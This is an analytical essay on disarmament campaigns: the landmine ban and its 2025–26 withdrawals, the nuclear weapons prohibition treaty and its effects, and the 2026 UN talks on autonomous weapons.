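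In 1992 the Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty* warned that only a threat of force would deter a government from building an illegal stockpile, and that the United States would already have disarmed itself. The Syrian case supports the warning about enforcement, since Assad joined the treaty under threat and cheated once the threat had faded. The paper was less accurate about the danger to the United States, which could respond to a chemical attack with far more effective weapons.

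### Landmines and the Ottawa process

Six organisations, including Human Rights Watch, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. They argued that the mines kill civilians for decades after a war and that their military usefulness could not justify this. That October, the United States suspended exports of antipersonnel mines.

President Clinton endorsed the "eventual elimination" of anti-personnel landmines at the UN General Assembly in September 1994. That December, American diplomats promoted a resolution that linked progress toward this goal to the development of "viable and humane alternatives". Neither the speech nor the resolution set a date for elimination. Governments then tried to strengthen an existing agreement on conventional weapons, but any one of them could block a decision. The talks produced new restrictions on mines in May 1996, but no ban.

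In October 1996, Canada held a conference in Ottawa for governments sympathetic to a ban on landmines. At the end, its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by inviting them back to sign a treaty before the end of 1997. Austria drafted a text, and the final negotiations in Oslo allowed a two-thirds majority to settle disputes, so governments that wanted a weaker treaty could stay away but not block the others. Campaigners against nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons later copied the method.

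Clinton's government had wanted to negotiate in the Conference on Disarmament, which also decides by consensus and has never begun formal negotiations on a ban. It joined the Oslo talks late and asked for exceptions for Korea and for mines packed with anti-tank mines, and for a delay before the ban took effect. The other governments refused. The United States withdrew, and the others adopted the treaty the next day, 18 September 1997. The treaty bans the use, production, transfer and stockpiling of antipersonnel mines, and gives members four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land.

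### What Clinton's endorsement did

Clinton's speech probably helped make a ban respectable. Campaigners could quote the leader of the world's strongest military power, and other governments could no longer call the idea absurd. But the campaign, the Red Cross and several members of Congress had already called for a ban, and the treaty came from governments that ignored his preferred timetable. His goal also gave American diplomats a reason to insist on consensus talks. If the other governments had agreed to wait, the word "eventual" would have served as an excuse for delay.

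Despite the endorsement, the United States did not join the treaty. In BNN Bloomberg's *Ukraine and five other countries leaving Canada-led treaty that banned landmines* (2025), Axworthy recalls that Clinton came "very close" to signing but met resistance from the Pentagon. He says the Americans instead promised to follow 90 percent of the treaty's standards and to keep paying for mine clearance and aid to victims.

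The United States never joined the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, but for a long time it mostly acted in line with it. It became one of the largest donors to mine clearance, and its forces laid almost no antipersonnel mines after the 1991 Gulf War. Clinton promised in 1998 to join by 2006 if the Pentagon found alternatives, but his successor dropped the promise. Clinton's stated goal of eliminating the mines very likely encouraged this restraint, but it cannot explain the US ban on exporting them, which began two years before his 1994 speech announcing the goal.

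The restraint weakened when it became difficult to maintain. President Biden's policy of June 2022 ruled out transfers of antipersonnel mines, but in November 2024 he sent some to Ukraine. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the campaign's annual survey, describes this as an apparent reversal of the 1992 ban on exports. In 2025, the Trump administration lifted earlier limits on use. The following year's survey, quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026), reports signs that American aircraft may have scattered anti-vehicle mines in Iran in March 2026. The treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines, but the system involved normally drops antipersonnel mines with them.

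### Stockpiles, production and casualties

The best evidence that the landmine treaty changed conduct is the destruction of stockpiles. By November 2026, 94 countries had destroyed more than 55 million mines, and 32 had cleared all known antipersonnel mines from their territory, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Some armies would have scrapped old mines anyway, but so many probably wouldn't have done so within a few years without a treaty deadline.

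Production also fell among countries that had not joined the treaty. More than 50 countries had once made antipersonnel mines. In 2025 ICBL-CMC listed only 12 non-members that made them or kept the option to, and thought just four were active: India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea. Demand had shrunk because most possible buyers had joined the ban. The ban did not persuade governments that valued mines highly, and Russia has used them extensively in Ukraine.

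The effect on casualties is harder to measure. Último Segundo's *A volta das minas terrestres* (2026) gives about 25,000 casualties in 1999 and 3,300 in 2013. The first figure appears to be one of the rough estimates in use at the time, since the campaign counted only about 9,000 individual cases in 1999. Measured from that count, casualties had fallen by almost two-thirds by 2013. The end of several wars and better clearance contributed to the fall, though the treaty helped raise money for clearance.

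Casualties have since risen again, to 6,279 in 2024 and 6,929 in 2025. These totals also include casualties from unexploded shells and other remnants of war. Myanmar and Syria, which are not parties to the treaty, accounted for half of the 2025 total. Many casualties come from improvised mines laid by rebel groups, which cannot join the treaty.

In 2014 the members also set a more ambitious goal, aspiring to complete all mine clearance by 2025. Only five finished in the years that followed, and most of the countries still clearing mines had been doing so for 20 years or more. The target date did little to help governments that lacked money or faced armed conflict.

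### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

No country had left the landmine treaty before 2025, when five NATO members that border Russia gave notice that they would withdraw. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. After Lebanon joined in 2026, the treaty had 162 members, down from 166 a year earlier.

In a joint statement in March 2025, the Baltic and Polish defence ministers said that the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown significantly and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister said his country faced no immediate military threat but should prepare for a changing situation.

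Military advisers in Latvia, Estonia and Finland had recently been less worried than their governments. In a January 2024 assessment cited by ICBL-CMC, the Latvian military opposed leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Its commander explained that mines do little against mechanised troops, that the army had more effective weapons, and that guarding minefields day and night would take too many soldiers. In December 2024 Estonia's commander also saw no current need to leave. Finland's armed forces had said in 2022 that antipersonnel mines were not a critical capability.

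Russia was already fighting in Ukraine when all three assessments were made, so the invasion alone can't explain the change. The governments may have wanted to reassure voters and to show Moscow that it would suffer heavy losses if it attacked. They may also have doubted in early 2025 that the United States would defend them. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the treaty.

Supporters of withdrawal cite Ukraine's experience. Defense News' *Kyiv plans exit from anti-landmine treaty as mines litter Ukraine* (2025) quotes Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian member of parliament, who wrote that his country could not "remain bound by restrictions when the enemy faces none". Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International replies in Portal Obronny's *Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób* (2026) that nobody in the Polish debate produced data showing that antipersonnel mines had stopped Russian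 troops. Minefields slowed Ukraine's own offensive in 2023, but the Russians had combined antipersonnel mines with anti-vehicle mines, artillery and trenches, so it is hard to say how much the banned mines added.

Ukraine cannot legally leave the landmine ban treaty during the war, because the treaty delays a warring member's withdrawal until the conflict ends. In July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the treaty instead, which Human Rights Watch calls unlawful. Ukraine has since made and used mines, including some dropped by drones.

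Mines are returning to European arsenals. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million, and Finland plans to begin making one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Simone Wisotzki, a German peace researcher, told Deutsche Welle that European governments had set a dangerous precedent for other members that face a threat, according to Último Segundo.

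All five governments had voted for the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty and had condemned Russia's use of mines. Critics could quote these statements back to them, but doing so made no difference. Rhetorical entrapment works best when being inconsistent would hurt a government more than keeping its promise, and by 2025 these governments thought that keeping theirs might leave their countries insecure.

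### What made these weapons easier to give up

The weapons differed from nuclear weapons in several ways that affect how far the two bans can serve as precedents.

| | Chemical weapons | Antipersonnel mines | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military value | Low against troops with protective equipment | Modest, but higher for a country that fears invasion | Very high in the eyes of their holders |
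| Substitutes | Conventional and nuclear weapons | Anti-vehicle mines, artillery, sensors and drones | None of similar power and cost |
| Verification | Difficult, but a small hidden stock changes little | Mostly self-reporting | Difficult, and a small hidden stock could be decisive |
| Holders | Eight declared stockpiles | More than 90 countries that later destroyed stocks, plus others outside the treaty | Nine |

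Military value seems to have mattered most. According to a note to a 1970s Department of Defense position paper on chemical weapons, the United States had signed an unverifiable ban on biological weapons partly because it did not think the weapons were particularly efficient. Landmines became harder to give up when governments near Russia began to value them more.

Having substitutes also made chemical disarmament easier. When the United States gave up chemical retaliation, it still had nuclear weapons and the world's strongest air force. A country that gave up its last nuclear weapon would have no comparable substitute, as Reagan's Joint Chiefs found when they estimated the cost of replacing only the missiles.

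Verification was less of an obstacle than Bush suggested in his speech. A government that hid 50 tonnes of nerve agent would gain little against a well-equipped army, so inspectors did not have to find everything. Schelling and Halperin argued that a total ban on missiles would be different, because a government could gain a large advantage by hiding a few.

The large number of countries holding landmines helped the campaign to ban them, because each government that destroyed its mines and cleared its land protected its own people, even if Russia and China did nothing. Most of the danger from nuclear weapons, by contrast, comes from a few large arsenals, so cuts depend on the governments that value those weapons most.

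### Why the pessimists were wrong

Soviet refusals depended on who was governing the Soviet Union, but the Association of the United States Army treated them as permanent. Axworthy showed that a landmine treaty could achieve much of its purpose without the great powers. People who thought a ban remote had generally assumed that those powers would have to agree to it. In both cases the main obstacle was a political choice, which can change faster than military technology.

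Pessimists about nuclear abolition could be making the same mistake about Russian or Chinese leaders. A friendlier government in Moscow might accept inspections that now look impossible, but it could not make a few hidden bombs harmless or erase the knowledge of how to build them.

Two successes are also too few to show how often sceptics are wrong when they call a goal unreachable. They were right about the Baruch Plan and Khrushchev's offer to disband all armies, and the goal of a mine-free world by 2025 seemed unrealistic and was.

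## The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons

After 2010, a growing number of governments without nuclear weapons stopped waiting for the nuclear powers to negotiate and began work on a treaty they could finish by themselves. They adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017. Its supporters wanted to eliminate every nuclear weapon. They knew that no nuclear-armed government would sign, but they hoped the treaty would make the weapons harder to keep.

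### From humanitarian conferences to a treaty

In 2010 the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference expressed "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of nuclear weapons. Norway, Mexico and Austria followed this up with conferences on those consequences, in Oslo in 2013 and in Nayarit and Vienna in 2014. Scientists, relief workers and survivors described what a nuclear explosion does to a city and why no aid agency could cope with one. The five recognised nuclear powers boycotted the Oslo meeting, but the United States and Britain attended the one in Vienna.

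A debate about burns and hospital beds suited countries without nuclear weapons. Governments with arsenals and secret intelligence can claim to know best about deterrence, but they have no such advantage when the subject is injuries and medical care. In a speech published in Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *International symposium is held in Hiroshima to discuss nuclear weapons ban treaty*, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), founded in 2007, says it set out to move the debate away from military strategy and cites the landmine campaign as a precedent.

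At the end of the Vienna conference, Austria pledged to help fill a "legal gap", since treaties banned biological and chemical weapons but none expressly banned nuclear ones. More than 120 governments eventually endorsed the pledge. They had different grievances, but Ritchie and Egeland argue in *The diplomacy of resistance* that the movement held together because organisers steered all of them towards one treaty within the UN. In December 2016 the General Assembly voted to start negotiations by 113 votes to 35, with 13 abstentions. The Assembly decides by majority, so the nuclear powers could not block the talks as they could in the Conference on Disarmament.

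On 7 July 2017, 122 countries voted for the treaty, the Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part, and nearly all their allies also stayed away. The treaty came into force on 22 January 2021. According to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, members may not develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, host another country's, or help anyone else do these things. They must also assist victims of nuclear use and testing.

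The treaty allows a nuclear-armed state to join first and disarm afterwards, within a limit that members later set at ten years. The text, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), leaves verification to a "competent international authority" that the members have not yet chosen. The negotiators thus postponed the problem of verification, which had defeated most earlier plans to eliminate nuclear weapons.

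By December 2026 the treaty had 75 members and another 26 signatories, according to the Associated Press report *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, published by WPXI. Together, these states make up just over half of the 197 whose conduct the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor (2026) assesses. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has signed, and all nine boycotted the treaty's first review conference, which ended on 4 December.

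### Whether stigma works

The Strategist's *Nuclear norms and the UN ban treaty* (2017) describes the treaty's main purpose as stigmatising nuclear weapons so that countries that have them move towards disarmament. Laura Considine, who studies nuclear politics, explains that supporters expected a norm against possession to strengthen as more states joined, even though the nuclear-armed states and their allies would refuse at first.

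In *A theory of nuclear disarmament*, the political scientist Kjølv Egeland looks for evidence that such pressure can make a country disarm. He examines South Africa, which built nuclear weapons and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which gave up weapons inherited from the Soviet Union. Officials in all four wanted other governments to accept their countries. A senior Ukrainian said that disarming would give his country "a kind of passport to the international community of civilized nations". Egeland concludes that stigma and open political conflict over the weapons are necessary for disarmament.

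Four cases are too few to establish a necessary condition, and all four countries disarmed during a change of regime or just after independence. South Africa had kept its weapons secret, so its leaders never had to tell the public that the country could do without a deterrent they had praised for decades. The norm that influenced these governments came mainly from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which never put the same stigma on Britain or France. The ban treaty's supporters want to end the exemption for such countries, and the four cases don't show whether they can.

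The treaty may have had some effect on what governments say. Its members condemned all nuclear threats in June 2022, and that November the G20 countries, which include Russia and five other nuclear powers, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". But Russia's threats over Ukraine gave the G20 countries a strong reason to say so even without the treaty.

It is hard to find any effect of the treaty on arsenals. In March 2026 President Macron announced that France would increase its stock of 290 warheads, according to The Korea Herald's *'Looming' risk of nuclear arms race, UN proliferation meeting hears*. UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026) reports that the president of the UN General Assembly told the treaty's review conference he expected the world's arsenal to grow.

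Melissa Parke, who heads ICAN, told reporters that the conference had nonetheless influenced nuclear powers. Britain had opened an inquiry into the treatment of veterans of its nuclear tests a week earlier, and France had just expanded compensation for people harmed by its own tests. The only evidence WPXI quotes for the link is the timing and her remark that both governments knew the subject was important to the conference. Veterans and test victims had been campaigning in both countries for decades. The treaty's effect is clearer in the case of the UN programme to match communities damaged by testing with offers of money, which treaty members agreed to at the conference, though they put off creating a permanent trust fund.

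### Pressure on allies

Supporters expected more from the democracies that rely on American nuclear weapons, where voters could demand that their government sign the treaty. In an early test, the Dutch parliament, prompted by a citizens' petition, pushed its government to join the 2017 negotiations, which every other NATO member avoided. The government took part but cast the only vote against the treaty.

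Public pressure also got some allies to attend the first meeting of the treaty's members, in June 2022. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway observed it despite strong pressure from the United States and NATO's secretary general, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW*. Finland and Sweden, which had just applied to join NATO, also came. None of the six has signed the treaty. Germany and Norway stayed away from the third meeting, in March 2025, and Finland and Sweden now belong to NATO. The war in Ukraine made these governments more anxious to keep American protection, while Russia's threats made nuclear weapons look more dangerous.

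Japan refused to send even an observer to the treaty's 2022 meeting, although it ought to be the most promising country for this strategy. It has a large public movement against nuclear weapons, led by survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and its governments have long presented themselves as leaders on disarmament. Japan was absent again in March 2025, though the government said it had seriously considered going, according to APLN's *Hibakusha's Call*.

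### The survey experiments

Three American political scientists, Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog, tested whether governments could turn their citizens against the treaty. They ran similar experiments in Japan and the United States in August 2019. In Japan, all participants first read a neutral description of the treaty, and the researchers then randomly divided them into groups. They asked one group immediately whether Japan should join, and showed each of the other groups an argument against joining before asking. Three of the arguments came from government statements, and the fourth was an invented claim that most people who had given similar answers to the respondent opposed the treaty.

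*Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty* (Baron, Gibbons and Herzog, 2020) reports a survey of 1,333 people in Japan. Of the 260 who read no argument, 75% wanted Japan to join the treaty, 17.7% did not and 7.3% were undecided. Support was at least 65% in every age group, region, income bracket and party. Reading an argument made almost no difference. Support was between 72% and 75% in every experimental group, and none of the differences were statistically significant. With about 260 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real drop of five points, but not one of 15 or 20.

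In the United States, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, surveyed 1,219 people and got a very different result. Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, reran the analysis from the original data and found no serious errors. They report that about 72% of women and 58% of men supported joining when they had read no argument against it, which makes roughly 65% overall. The arguments lowered support as follows:

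| Argument | What Americans read | Change in support |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | The treaty has weak verification and enforcement | −19.1 points |
| Security | The country needs its weapons for protection against other nuclear powers | −17.0 points |
| Social pressure | People like you oppose the treaty | −10.4 points |
| Norms | The treaty could undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty | −8.4 points |

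The institutional and security arguments were each enough to turn a majority for the treaty into a minority. The effect of the norms argument was only about 1.9 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. Daarstad and colleagues also found that the security argument cut women's support by almost 28 points and men's by fewer than eight. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, who ran the original study, had not planned that comparison and said in their reply, *Gender Analysis and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2023), that the finding surprised them.

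The arguments did little to change how Americans felt about nuclear weapons themselves, but people who disliked the weapons became less willing to support the United States joining the treaty. A campaign could therefore persuade people that nuclear weapons are wrong and still lose a vote on the treaty once officials started to talk about verification.

Participants in the experiments saw only one side of the debate and gave their opinions immediately. In a real debate, campaigners would reply, and some of the effect would probably fade. The Japanese survey ran from 9 to 12 August, starting on the anniversary of the Nagasaki bombing, when support may be unusually high. A poll that the broadcaster NHK published the same year found 65.9% in favour. Herzog and colleagues wonder what their American results would look like after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

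Baron and colleagues concluded that Japan's leaders could not evade the treaty and would have to do something to restore their credibility. Japanese opinion was as firm as they found, but it has not forced the government to join the treaty or even attend its meetings as an observer. Few voters choose a party because of its position on the treaty, and the U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *Talking Points* explains that national security now dominates Japanese politics because of threats from China, North Korea and Russia. A survey can show that people would welcome a policy without showing that they would punish a government for refusing it. Other allied governments have even less to fear from their voters, most of whom rarely discuss nuclear weapons.

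### Divestment

Campaigners also hoped the treaty would persuade banks and pension funds to stop investing in companies that make nuclear weapons. Some did. In January 2018, six months after the treaty's adoption, ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, announced it would sell its holdings in such companies.

Investors did not need a treaty to divest from makers of nuclear weapons, as Norway's government fund had excluded several of them in 2006. The financial effect of divestment is also likely to be small. The companies are mostly large aerospace and defence firms that sell to governments, and when one fund sells their shares, another buys them. A boycott would have to be very wide to raise the price of a missile, and even then a determined government would pay. Divestment has probably done more to publicise the treaty than to hinder the building of weapons. Since 2022, several European investors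 have relaxed their limits on arms companies.

### The objections

Critics of the treaty say it deepens the split between nuclear and non-nuclear countries and so damages the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Egeland (2021), in *Nuclear Weapons and Adversarial Politics*, reports their fear that it will undermine consensus and hamper existing efforts. The fear is reasonable, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences can only decide by consensus. Yet none of the three failed reviews broke down over the ban, and the first predated it.

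Supporters reply that the two treaties fit together because the ban carries out Article VI and closes a gap in the older treaty, which never expressly outlawed the weapons, as the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* explains. No country has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty for the ban, which supports their view. Kyrgyzstan announced at a preparatory meeting of the older treaty in 2025 that it would join the newer one, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025). Do Hung Viet, who presided over the failed review in May 2026, told the ban treaty's conference six months later that its role was essential, VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* reports.

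Egeland replies that there was little consensus for the treaty to damage. In *Who stole disarmament?* (2020), he argues that the cooperation of the 1990s was never on course for abolition, and that nostalgia for it discredits new approaches. If he is right that disarmament requires political conflict, then division is part of how the treaty is supposed to work. His argument is less persuasive because the conflict has not yet produced any disarmament.

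Critics also object that the treaty puts pressure on democracies but not on autocracies. Campaigners can lobby parliament in Berlin but might be arrested for trying the same in Beijing. In *The New American Nuclear Consensus*, written for the Heritage Foundation, Peters (2024) writes that disarmament advocates "have no counterparts in Beijing or Moscow" and that their arguments only weaken the United States. The declaration of June 2022 gives the critics some support, because it condemned nuclear threats without naming Russia, which had been making them for months.

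Supporters can answer that the treaty's rules apply to everyone, and that China and Russia also want the goodwill of the African, Asian and Latin American countries that make up most of its membership. They can also point to Kazakhstan, where a popular movement against nuclear testing helped to break up the Soviet Union. But that movement grew while Gorbachev was loosening controls on protest, and nothing like it could operate openly in Russia or China today. The critics are right that the treaty puts more pressure on democracies. This imbalance has done little damage so far because the democracies have resisted the pressure too. If Germany asked the United States to remove its nuclear weapons from German territory while Russia kept its own in Belarus, the objection would become much more serious.

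### Egeland's argument about legitimation

In *The Ideology of Nuclear Order*, Egeland (2021) argues that the promise to eliminate nuclear weapons helps the nuclear powers keep them. Since the 1960s, he writes, officials and experts in these countries have presented their policy as a sensible middle way between a nuclear free-for-all and rapid disarmament. They call zero the long-term vision, which makes keeping the weapons look like a temporary responsibility. But they also assume that states naturally want nuclear weapons and that any large change would be dangerous. On those assumptions, the right moment for zero never comes, so a government can sincerely promise it indefinitely without having to act on it in any particular year.

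Egeland finds these views stated most clearly in the articles by Shultz, Perry, Kissinger and Nunn. He argues that people who hold them make assumptions that defeat their stated goal, but he does not accuse them of lying. As evidence, he quotes American, French and Chinese diplomats who, in the UN debates before the ban negotiations, defended their own approach as pragmatic, realistic or practical while rejecting a treaty for the goal they said they shared. He adds that after more than fifty years, governments have not completed any of the main steps they call practical, such as bringing a test ban into force.

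Brad Roberts argues that the public in democracies will not support deterrence for long without the goal of eliminating nuclear weapons, which unintentionally supports part of Egeland's argument. The two seem to agree that the promise of disarmament helps sustain public support for deterrence, but disagree about whether that is good.

If the promise of disarmament protects the arsenals, a government that drops it should find its weapons harder to justify. George W. Bush's government disowned the disarmament steps of 2000, and by official figures the American stockpile fell by about half during his presidency, from roughly 10,500 warheads in 2001 to 5,300 in 2008. Under Obama, who revived the promise, the stockpile fell by about a fifth, from 5,100 in 2009 to 4,000 in 2016, and he committed large sums to replacing the missiles, submarines and bombers. The comparison partly supports Egeland,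 since the president who promised zero cut less and built more. But Bush's officials got rid of warheads they considered surplus, and there is little sign that dropping the promise forced them to.

The events of 2025 and 2026 count against the argument more clearly. The five recognised nuclear powers removed disarmament commitments from the draft at the 2026 review, and France announced that it would enlarge its arsenal. None of these governments seems to have had trouble justifying its weapons at home. They pointed to Russia, China or each other, and fear of a rival justified the weapons at least as well as the goal of eliminating them. The test is incomplete because disarmament language has not disappeared, and Trump still talks about "denuclearization". These events also don't show that the promise of disarmament had been limiting arsenals, since worsening relations could explain both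 the growth in weapons and the decline in disarmament language.

Egeland could reply that leaders give up the promise only when a frightened public no longer asks for one. That is plausible, but his argument would then apply only to calmer periods such as the 1990s, when voters and allies felt safe enough to ask what the weapons were for.

One account holds that promising disarmament reassures critics. Rhetorical entrapment predicts instead that critics will use the promise to make the government act. The ban treaty fits neither account very well. More than 120 governments were not satisfied with the promise and wrote it into law. The nuclear powers then had to explain why they would not sign a treaty for something they claimed to want. They called it impractical, lost little by saying so, and kept their weapons. Scherzinger's "rhetorical hollowing" describes this better, because the promise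 no longer reassured its audience but still did not bind the governments that had made it.

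## The call for an autonomous weapons treaty by 2026

Governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons, unlike the supporters of the nuclear ban, have spent more than ten years in a forum where any member can block one. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked them to finish the treaty by 2026. At the last major conference before that deadline, in November 2026, governments could not agree even to start negotiating.

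### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Anews, a Turkish news channel, explains that a person activates the weapon, which then attacks when its sensors detect something that fits a preset description. The operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit, when, or where.

The definition depends on what a weapon does, so an autonomous weapon need not look like a robot or use AI. A ship's gun that fires by itself at any incoming missile may qualify, while an advanced drone does not if its pilot chooses every target. A software update might make the same drone autonomous, and an inspector would find that change hard to detect.

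Armies have begun to use autonomous weapons, though it is often unclear how much a human was involved in a given attack. Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* cites New York Times reporting that Russia was using drones in Ukraine that can identify and strike a target without a human making the final decision.

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, has demanded binding rules on autonomous weapons since 2013. The coalition and the International Committee of the Red Cross want to ban those that target people or have effects that nobody can adequately predict or control, and to restrict the rest.

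### From the first talks to the deadline

The UN talks began in Geneva in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that now has 128 members. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding agreement to ensure "meaningful human control". According to Human Rights Watch's *Majority call for a new ban treaty to retain human control* (2018), a clear majority wanted treaty negotiations, but Australia, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United States opposed them. The meeting recommended only that members continue the talks.

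At the convention's review conference in December 2021, Russia, the United States, India and Israel did the most to prevent negotiations, as Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) recounts. Few governments supported a United States proposal to spend two years on a voluntary code of conduct. The members settled on ten days of talks in 2022 about "possible measures".

On 5 October 2023 Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, jointly urged governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026, Computer Weekly reported. Six weeks later the convention's members asked a group of government experts to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Human Rights Watch, 2024). That wording allowed opponents of a treaty to join the drafting without accepting that the result would be binding.

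It is not clear that the people who called for a treaty by 2026 thought the goal was unreachable. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (August 2026) said that starting negotiations had "never been more feasible". But shortly before the November conference, Beatrice Fihn, who used to lead the campaign against nuclear weapons, thought it would take a miracle for governments to agree on negotiations there.

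### The consensus rule

The convention's members decide by consensus, so one objection defeats a proposal that the other 127 support. The countries investing most in autonomous weapons are members, and they have little reason to accept limits on weapons they expect to need. Their objections also affect drafts long before any decision. In 2025 Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Russia called the phrase subjective, and the United States said existing law did not require it. Austria and Belgium would have preferred the stronger word "meaningful".

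A member can also hold up the talks over an unrelated issue. Before the 2026 conference, Russia was fighting over procedure to stop the European Union from using the meeting to denounce the war in Ukraine, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*.

The convention's members can agree on a ban by consensus, as they did in 1995 with blinding lasers, which few armies then thought they needed. One advantage of requiring consensus is that any treaty would have the consent of the countries that make the weapons. But autonomous drones are already useful to armies in Ukraine, so the countries that make them are much less likely to agree to a ban.

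### The General Assembly votes

The General Assembly decides by majority, and its resolutions on autonomous weapons are not binding. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on the subject every year since 2023.

| Year | What the resolution called for | Votes in favour in the First Committee |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A report on the subject by the Secretary-General | 164 |
| 2024 | Talks in New York open to every UN member | 161 |
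| 2025 | Completing the experts' draft "with a view to future negotiations" | 156 |
| 2026 | Negotiating rules on autonomous weapons | 163 |

The full Assembly approved the first resolution with 152 votes. It approved the second by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, as Human Rights Watch (2024) reported.

On 29 October 2026, the committee voted 163 to 5 in favour, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Belarus and Israel, which had abstained in 2023, voted against. The number in favour has hardly changed, although the resolutions have gone from requesting a report to urging negotiations. Supporters did not win over the countries that could block a treaty in Geneva.

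China abstained in 2026. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, told Excélsior that China is deliberately ambiguous, saying it will favour a binding treaty once conditions are ripe. This is close to legitimation, because China can endorse the goal while developing the weapons, and can decide for itself when conditions are ripe.

### The conference of November 2026

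Support for negotiations grew quickly in the months before the conference. At the experts' meeting in March, the number of governments ready to negotiate from the chair's draft rose from over 40 to over 70 in a week, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the text did not reflect all the progress but was enough to begin negotiations. Stop Killer Robots complained that the experts had not dealt with weapons that target people, which it most wanted banned.

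In early October the United States proposed a five-year process to produce a non-binding document, while campaigners and the Red Cross wanted a binding one within a year.

The conference opened on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating binding rules to prohibit or restrict autonomous weapons. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 governments in favour of a binding agreement. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed one. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) says that Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled. Delegates reached a compromise after 4 a.m. on 21 November.

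The compromise gives the experts 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, alongside other possible measures. In 2028 they are to recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol to the convention. The compromise does not settle whether there will be any new obligations. Governments that oppose a treaty say that existing law is enough, and they might accept a document that only explains it. Members would have to adopt a protocol by consensus, so the same governments could block it in 2028.

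Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could take a more pessimistic view. She told reporters that a binding agreement was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and urged governments to find a way to act on the 163 votes in New York.

Campaigners were harsher about the decision, which Fihn said put off the problem for two more years. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate" in AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The group also objected that governments had excluded campaigners and observers from many of the discussions.

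### Whether the deadline mattered

The convention's members have promised a little more with each decision. In 2021 they agreed to discuss possible measures, in 2023 to draft elements of an instrument, and in 2026 to develop the instrument itself. The second decision came soon after Guterres and Spoljaric set their deadline, which may have helped bring it about. The third gave the experts two years and left the legal form undecided, which was closer to what campaigners wanted than the five-year, non-binding process the United States had offered. Pressure from the majority probably helped shorten the timetable, and the deadline was part of that pressure.

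But the convention holds a review conference every five years, so governments would have faced a decision in 2026 even without Guterres's deadline. The experts' mandate was also due to end that year. These dates could explain the rush of support in March as well as the deadline could. There is also no sign that the deadline changed the position of the United States, Russia or Israel. The three countries had never accepted it, so critics could not accuse them of breaking a promise, the way they can accuse the nuclear powers of neglecting Article VI.

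The deadline mainly gave supporters a common date to organise around and a way to measure the failure. It also made the result look worse, because in 2026 campaigners compared the mandate with a finished treaty. They would have found the same mandate encouraging in 2021. Guterres leaves office at the end of the year, so somebody else will have to press governments to meet the new date of 2028.

### Leaving the consensus forum

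Supporters of a treaty have three ways to negotiate despite the objections. The first is to use Article 8 of the convention, which allows any member to propose a new protocol. If a majority of members agree, the UN must call a conference to negotiate it. A majority is 65 members, and Stop Killer Robots counted 66 that were ready to negotiate on the experts' text, but some of them might refuse to bypass the United States. Opponents could also attend and insist that the conference decide by consensus.

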